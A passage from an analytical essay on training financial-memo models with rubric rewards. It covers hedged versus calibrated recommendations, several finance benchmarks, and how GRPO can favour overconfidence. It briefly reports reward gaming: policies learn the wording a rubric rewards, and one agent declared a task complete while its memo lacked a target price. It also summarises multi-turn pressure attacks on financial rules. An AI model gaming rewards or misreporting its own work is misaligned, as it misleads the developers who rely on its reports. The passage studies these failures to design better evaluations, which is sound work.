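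The researchers' second measure doesn't require another judge. The policy writes answers with access to the rubric, and the measure compares how likely it was to write them with the rubric and without it. The difference shrinks as training succeeds. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. The training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so nobody could have used it to decide when to stop.

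However, neither measure tests whether the rubric itself is sound. With the stronger judge, they showed no problem with the training run, yet the panel preferred the untrained model's medical answers when judging without the rubric. To catch padding that the rubric rewards, bankers would need to compare memos the model wrote before and after training, without seeing the criteria, and choose which they would rather take to the committee.

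## Hedging and conviction in investment recommendations

A recommendation can be as hard to prove wrong as a generic risk warning. Suppose Norvane's shares trade at €37 and a memo seems to recommend buying them. It advises readers to "accumulate on weakness" and puts fair value at €35 to €55, but it doesn't say what price counts as weakness or when the shares should reach fair value. No later price could contradict this memo, because a fall to €30 would be a chance to accumulate and a rise to €50 would still be within the range.

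A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time. One outcome can't disprove a 60% forecast, but a record of several hundred forecasts can show that the forecaster is miscalibrated. A firmly worded recommendation is mere assertion unless its conviction follows from evidence about the company.

A rubric with the criteria "gives a clear recommendation" and "acknowledges uncertainty" would miss both distinctions. The last two columns show how a judge would probably mark four recommendations:

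| Type | Recommendation | Clear recommendation | Acknowledges uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncommittal wording | Accumulate on weakness, with fair value between €35 and €55 | Met | Met |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Buy, with a 60% chance of beating the index within a year. The shares are worth €42 at a WACC of 8% and €32 at 9%. Sell if the largest customer gives notice | Met | Met |
| Mere assertion | Strong buy, because Norvane is a clear winner | Met | Unmet |
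| Justified conviction | Sell, because the largest customer has given notice and losing it would raise leverage to 3.8x | Met | Unmet |

If each criterion is worth 5 points, the noncommittal memo scores the same as the calibrated one, and the assertion scores the same as the supported "sell". The noncommittal memo scores 5 points higher than the supported "sell", so GRPO would push the policy toward vagueness even when the evidence is strong.

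A "hold" recommendation can be a definite claim. At a WACC of 8.5%, Norvane's shares are worth about €36.50, so a "hold" is a forecast that the price will change little over the next year. A judge that accepts only "buy" or "sell" as clear would train the policy to recommend one of them even when the analysis supports neither.

### What existing criteria reward

Users often want a report to commit to a view. One request in FinResearchBench II asks for a recommendation and target price for the electronics maker Luxshare Precision, and another asks which of two medical companies is the better investment. Luan and colleagues have the judge answer only "yes" or "no" for each criterion, without an explanation. That is enough to check whether a report contains a target price, but for a criterion such as "gives a clear recommendation", it doesn't show whether the judge credited a supported view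 or a firm tone.

PRBench (Akyürek et al.) defines handling uncertainty as "highlighting assumptions, proposing clarifying questions, or presenting alternative scenarios". Its risk disclosure category covers descriptions of related financial and regulatory risks. Neither definition mentions probabilities or requires the answer to explain what would change the advice.

Individual criteria can be stricter than the categories they belong to. One PRBench question is about keeping enough liquid assets without forced sales when the yield premium on government bonds jumps and lenders demand more collateral. A criterion worth the maximum 10 points requires at least three numerical warning signs, such as a liquidity ratio within 10 percentage points of the legal minimum. Another requires an explicit definition of failure, such as a ratio below 100% within five days.

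An investment rubric could use this form to require that a memo name an observable event, with a number, that would change the rating. For Norvane, that might be "sell if leverage exceeds 3.5x". The PRBench criterion gives examples of warning signs but doesn't require a reason for each threshold, so a model could pass with arbitrary thresholds. The investment version should also require the memo to explain why 3.5x matters, perhaps because a loan agreement sets that limit.

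GPT-5 scored highest on PRBench for both handling uncertainty and practical utility, the category for concrete guidance. This suggests that careful answers can give usable advice, although an answer could also earn points in both categories by mixing caveats with action points.

*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes CNFinBench, a benchmark of 29 types of financial task, and reports results for 22 models. One task checks whether a model can switch between roles, such as customer service, while maintaining "stable professional expression". That is a reasonable requirement for a customer-service agent. But an investment memo can present a guess in the same professional tone as a supported view, and some judges already favour confident wording, so a criterion for tone should carry little weight.

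The same benchmark has a more useful test of firmness. In 321 four-turn conversations, an attacker tries to talk the model into breaking financial rules, using tactics such as urgency and appeals to authority. Average violations rose by 159% in the second round. The test measures resistance to improper requests, not the quality of investment views, but a developer could test recommendations in a similar way. If a memo's rating changes when the user repeats a question more insistently without adding evidence, the model had little basis for its original conviction.

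### Claims that could turn out wrong

GAUGE comes closest to requiring a testable view. Lu and colleagues ask for a memo with three to five "falsifiable quantified claims" alongside the valuation workbook. "Norvane's EBITDA will exceed €105 million next year" would qualify, but "Norvane is well placed for growth" would not.

A falsifiable claim can still give the reader almost no useful information. An agent could predict that Norvane's EBITDA will stay above €20 million, which is very likely to be true but irrelevant to the decision. GAUGE also scores the work when the agent delivers it, so a claim gets the same credit whether or not it later comes true.

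A confident recommendation may contain little substance. In one memo, the agent Qwen3 Coder called Philip Morris "an attractive investment opportunity" but gave "a target price of per share", with no number. The agent had fixed a typing error in its code and declared the task complete without reopening the workbook. A judge checking only for a recommendation and a mention of a target price might accept the sentence, but it would fail a criterion that requires a number.

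Agents also rarely showed what would change their valuations. They passed GAUGE's check on the definition of free cash flow in 98% of applicable cases, but passed its check for a sensitivity analysis on operating drivers in only 9%. For Norvane, such an analysis would show how the value of the shares changes with sales volumes or the price of plastic. Without one, a committee can't tell whether a "buy" depends on a single optimistic assumption.

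### Conviction without evidence

Models can form firm views when the evidence supports neither side. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested six models of that time on 427 shares that had been in the S&P 500 for five years. For each share, another model wrote equal numbers of arguments for a 5% rise and a 5% fall. The six models then chose "buy" or "sell" ten times per share, with the arguments in random order. The researchers measured the strength of a preference as

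preference = |number of buys − number of sells| / 10

A model that always makes the same choice scores 1. A coin toss would average about 0.25, because ten tosses rarely split evenly. Across industries, Llama 4 Scout's averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 and GPT-4.1's from 0.34 to 0.48. Llama 4 Scout therefore strongly favoured one choice for most shares, even though the arguments on each side were balanced. "Hold" would have been the sensible answer, but the researchers didn't allow it, so the test doesn't show how often models favour one choice when they aren't forced to pick.

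DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, and most other models showed a weaker version of this pattern. These scores show only that the models were more consistent about large companies. They don't show a preference for large companies, as the researchers describe it, because the formula ignores whether a model chose "buy" or "sell". The researchers suggest that the training data contain more about well-known companies. If so, a model's conviction partly reflects how much its training data covered the company.

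The researchers also report that models often kept their initial view when the opposing evidence became stronger. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment is a reason not to treat a model's firmness as a sign that it has weighed the evidence.

### Following the analyst's rating

A model can also copy its conviction from the documents it reads. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies in nine sectors, each with a rating in its first sentence. They gave models three versions of each report: the original, one without the rating, and one with a fake rating that differed from the real one.

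| Model | Agreed with analyst, rating hidden | Agreed with analyst, rating shown | Followed the fake rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |

Some matches with a fake rating would occur by chance. When the real rating was hidden, GPT-5's rating differed from it in about 13% of reports, so a fake rating picked at random from the other two would have matched GPT-5's about 6% of the time. GPT-5 matched the fake rating in a third of cases. Hu and Zhao give an average match rate of about 30% across models, but the 19 figures in their table average 38%.

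A memo that copies a rating from one of its sources would pass the criterion "gives a clear recommendation" without any independent judgment. The rubric should instead check whether the rating follows from the memo's valuation. If the memo values Norvane at €32 a share and the market price is €37, a "buy" rating should fail no matter how many analysts recommend buying.

The analysts themselves rated 72% of the companies bullish, 27% neutral and only 0.3% bearish (26 of 8,868 reports). Hu and Zhao attribute this optimism to overconfidence and to incentives such as ties to investment banking. With so few bearish ratings, "neutral" may often be a polite "sell", though the counts can't confirm this. The reports all came from Yahoo Finance, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, a policy trained to imitate such reports would probably learn to recommend "buy" by default.

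Hu and Zhao compared the ratings with later share returns, labelling 30% of the outcomes bullish, 30% bearish and 40% neutral. The analysts were right 33% of the time, and so were most models when they saw the analysts' ratings. Removing sentences with strongly opinionated words raised accuracy, but the best model still reached only 37.7%, less than the 40% it would have scored by answering "neutral" every time. A reward for accuracy on these labels could therefore train a model to avoid taking a view.

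The researchers also fine-tuned small models to prefer independent answers to ones that followed the analyst. They produced the independent answers by giving a model the rating implied by the later return and telling it to write reasoning that led to that rating. They report that the fine-tuning reduced copying and improved accuracy. But if the report gave no real basis for predicting the return, the training example is a confident argument made up after the fact, much like the justifications that *Trade-R1*'s model learned to write.

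### Good reports with poor ratings

If rubrics captured sound judgment about shares, reports that scored higher should also give more profitable ratings. In *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote weekly reports on Microsoft, Tesla, Apple and Nvidia from January to March 2026, each with a rating from "strong sell" to "strong buy". A judge scored the reports out of 10 for accuracy, use of evidence and reasoning. Separately, the researchers calculated what an investor would have earned by following the ratings.

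The OpenClaw agent with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest. Its reports averaged 8.82, but its ratings lost money on average. An agent that wrote "hold" every week would have done better, because it would have taken no position and earned zero.

Across all 30 combinations of agent and model, higher report scores were associated with lower returns after adjusting for the share, the agent and the model, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The experiment could also have missed a real link in either direction. Three runs of all 30 combinations should produce 4,680 reports, but these cover only 52 separate outcomes, one for each of four shares in each of 13 weeks, and technology shares tend to move together.

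Language models also wrote the rubrics, and no expert checked them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may favour fluent writing over sound reasoning. Criteria written by experts might therefore predict returns better. The result is weak evidence against rubrics in general, but it shows that a high rubric score doesn't guarantee profitable ratings.

A separate daily trading test suggests that recent price moves were one source of the agents' conviction. The agents chose "hold" only about a quarter to a third of the time, and apparently took positions mostly in response to these moves. Their decisions to buy or sell had a correlation of about 0.3 with the share's return over the previous five days, and a slightly negative correlation with its return the next day. None of the 30 combinations made money on all four shares.

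### Treating a recommendation as an order

A clear rating may still be impossible to act on. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, had models specify which shares to buy and how much to spend. Software then checked three properties:

- **Validity** is the share of runs that break no rule, such as spending more cash than is available.
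- **Stability** is how much the recommendations overlap when the model answers the same request several times.
- **Agreement** is how closely the choices match those of a fixed reference policy.

In one case, the investor has $900 and pays a fee on each order of $2.50 for every $1,000 or part of it. The fee is $2.50 for a single $900 order but $5 in total for two $450 orders, so the software rejects the split. This check doesn't depend on whether the shares later rise.

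GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each answered 24 deliberately difficult requests three times. With a basic prompt, GPT-5.5 gave valid orders in 60% of runs and Opus in 53%. GPT-5.5 made mistakes with fees and minimum order sizes. Opus gave no amounts in 30 of its 72 runs.

Supplying the fee calculations raised validity to 100% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Opus, while explaining the rules in words had made almost no difference. Opus therefore seems to have left out the amounts because of the arithmetic, not because of doubt about the investments. A developer who sees a missing position size or target price should check whether the model was able to calculate it before concluding that it hedges too much.

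Agreement with a reference did not reliably indicate validity. In a larger test with simulated advisers, the adviser that matched the reference most closely, with an agreement score of 0.94, gave valid orders in only 58% of its runs. A rubric that compares a memo's rating with an expert's has a similar weakness, because the ratings can match even when the memo's reasoning or position size is wrong.

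Stability would be easy to measure in GRPO, since the policy already writes several memos on the same company. If nine of 16 memos end with a "buy" recommendation and seven with "sell", strong wording in any of them is unjustified. But a policy can also be consistently wrong, and Llama 4 Scout gave very stable answers when the arguments were evenly balanced. Developers should therefore treat instability as a warning sign but not reward stability by itself.

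### Scoring probabilities by outcomes

Rubric scores usually don't measure what happens after the report is written. In ICBCBench, for example, Li and colleagues base 80% of the report score on the expert rubric, 10% on whether citations support the claims and 10% on the quality of the sources. Adding an outcome score could test whether the report's confidence was justified.

The Brier score is a standard way to score a probability. If a memo gives Norvane a chance *p* of beating the index over a year, and *o* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is

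penalty = (p − o)²

Suppose the true chance is 0.6:

| Stated chance | Penalty if Norvane beats the index | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

If *p* is the probability stated in a memo and *q* is the true chance, the expected squared-error penalty (the Brier score) is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The stated probability doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the score rewards honest probabilities. A recommendation such as "accumulate on weakness" can't be scored until its writer restates it as the probability of a specific outcome by a given date.

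The table also shows that overconfidence raises the expected penalty much more than informative conviction lowers it. Forecasting 0.9 instead of 0.6 adds 0.09, while forecasting 0.6 instead of 0.5 removes only 0.01. That reduction has a standard deviation of about 0.098 per forecast, so its average would be two standard errors above zero after about 380 independent forecasts. The increase from forecasting 0.9 would reach the same threshold after about 43. *Herculean*'s 52 correlated outcomes might reveal extreme overconfidence, but not a modest ability to pick shares.

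### Why GRPO can still encourage overconfidence

Using the Brier score as a GRPO reward creates another problem. All memos in a group are about the same company, so they share the same outcome. Suppose one memo says 0.6 and the other says 0.9. If Norvane beats the index, the memo with 0.9 gets an advantage of +1. If it doesn't, that memo gets −1. Since the true chance is 0.6, its average advantage is

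0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2

Training would therefore favour the overconfident memo. The Brier score penalises being confidently wrong more than it rewards being confidently right, but dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. Under Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, the same memo has an average advantage of −0.045, so training would correctly discourage it.

Larger groups reduce the distortion but don't remove it. If five memos state probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, ordinary GRPO gives the highest average advantage to the memo that states 0.8. A developer who wants calibrated memos would need to change both the training algorithm and the reward.

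### Combining outcomes with credit for reasoning

Outcome scores have the same delays and gaps as rewards based on share prices, and they also don't measure the reasoning behind a forecast. Two memos that give the same event a probability of 0.6 receive the same penalty, even if one reached that number through careful analysis and the other picked it at random. A grader using a rubric can distinguish them immediately by checking the calculations and evidence behind the number.

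Adding the two scores would not automatically balance them. On the 40-point Norvane rubric, disclosing sources earns one point, or 0.025, which is two and a half times the expected gain from stating a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The policy would therefore learn the wording the rubric rewards much faster than calibration.

It would be more practical to use the rubric for training and keep outcomes for a later audit. The criteria would then need to require a form that someone can audit:

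| Vague criterion | Replacement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear recommendation | States a rating, a time horizon and what the return is compared with | Advice that fits any later price |
| Acknowledges uncertainty | Gives the probability that the recommendation succeeds and the evidence for it | Credit for a stock caveat |
| Gives a valuation range | Shows which assumptions produce each end of the range | A wide range with no explanation |
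| Discusses what could change | Names an observable event and explains why it would change the rating | Generic warnings |

The designer should split these criteria into single requirements before giving them to a judge. The supported "sell" would then lose points for omitting a probability but not for being firm, and it could earn those points by adding "85% likely to trail the index". A policy could still attach a made-up 60% to every memo, and only later outcomes can show whether its probabilities are calibrated.

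Shorter-term forecasts would make the audit faster. GAUGE-style claims about next quarter's revenue or debt could resolve within months, and 100 memos with four claims each would produce 400 outcomes. Claims from the same memo often succeed or fail together, so these outcomes would provide less information than 400 independent forecasts. The developer should choose the questions, because a policy could otherwise earn a low penalty by assigning 99% probability to events that are almost certain.

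None of these experiments measured whether the probabilities models state in investment memos are calibrated, or compared a model trained on vague recommendation criteria with one trained on testable criteria. Fin-Bias counts analysts' ratings but doesn't examine how analysts hedge in the text. To test the criteria, a developer could train two copies of the same policy with rubrics that differ only in this part. Bankers who haven't seen either rubric would then mark which recommendations they could act on, and the developer would score the dated forecasts as their outcomes become known.
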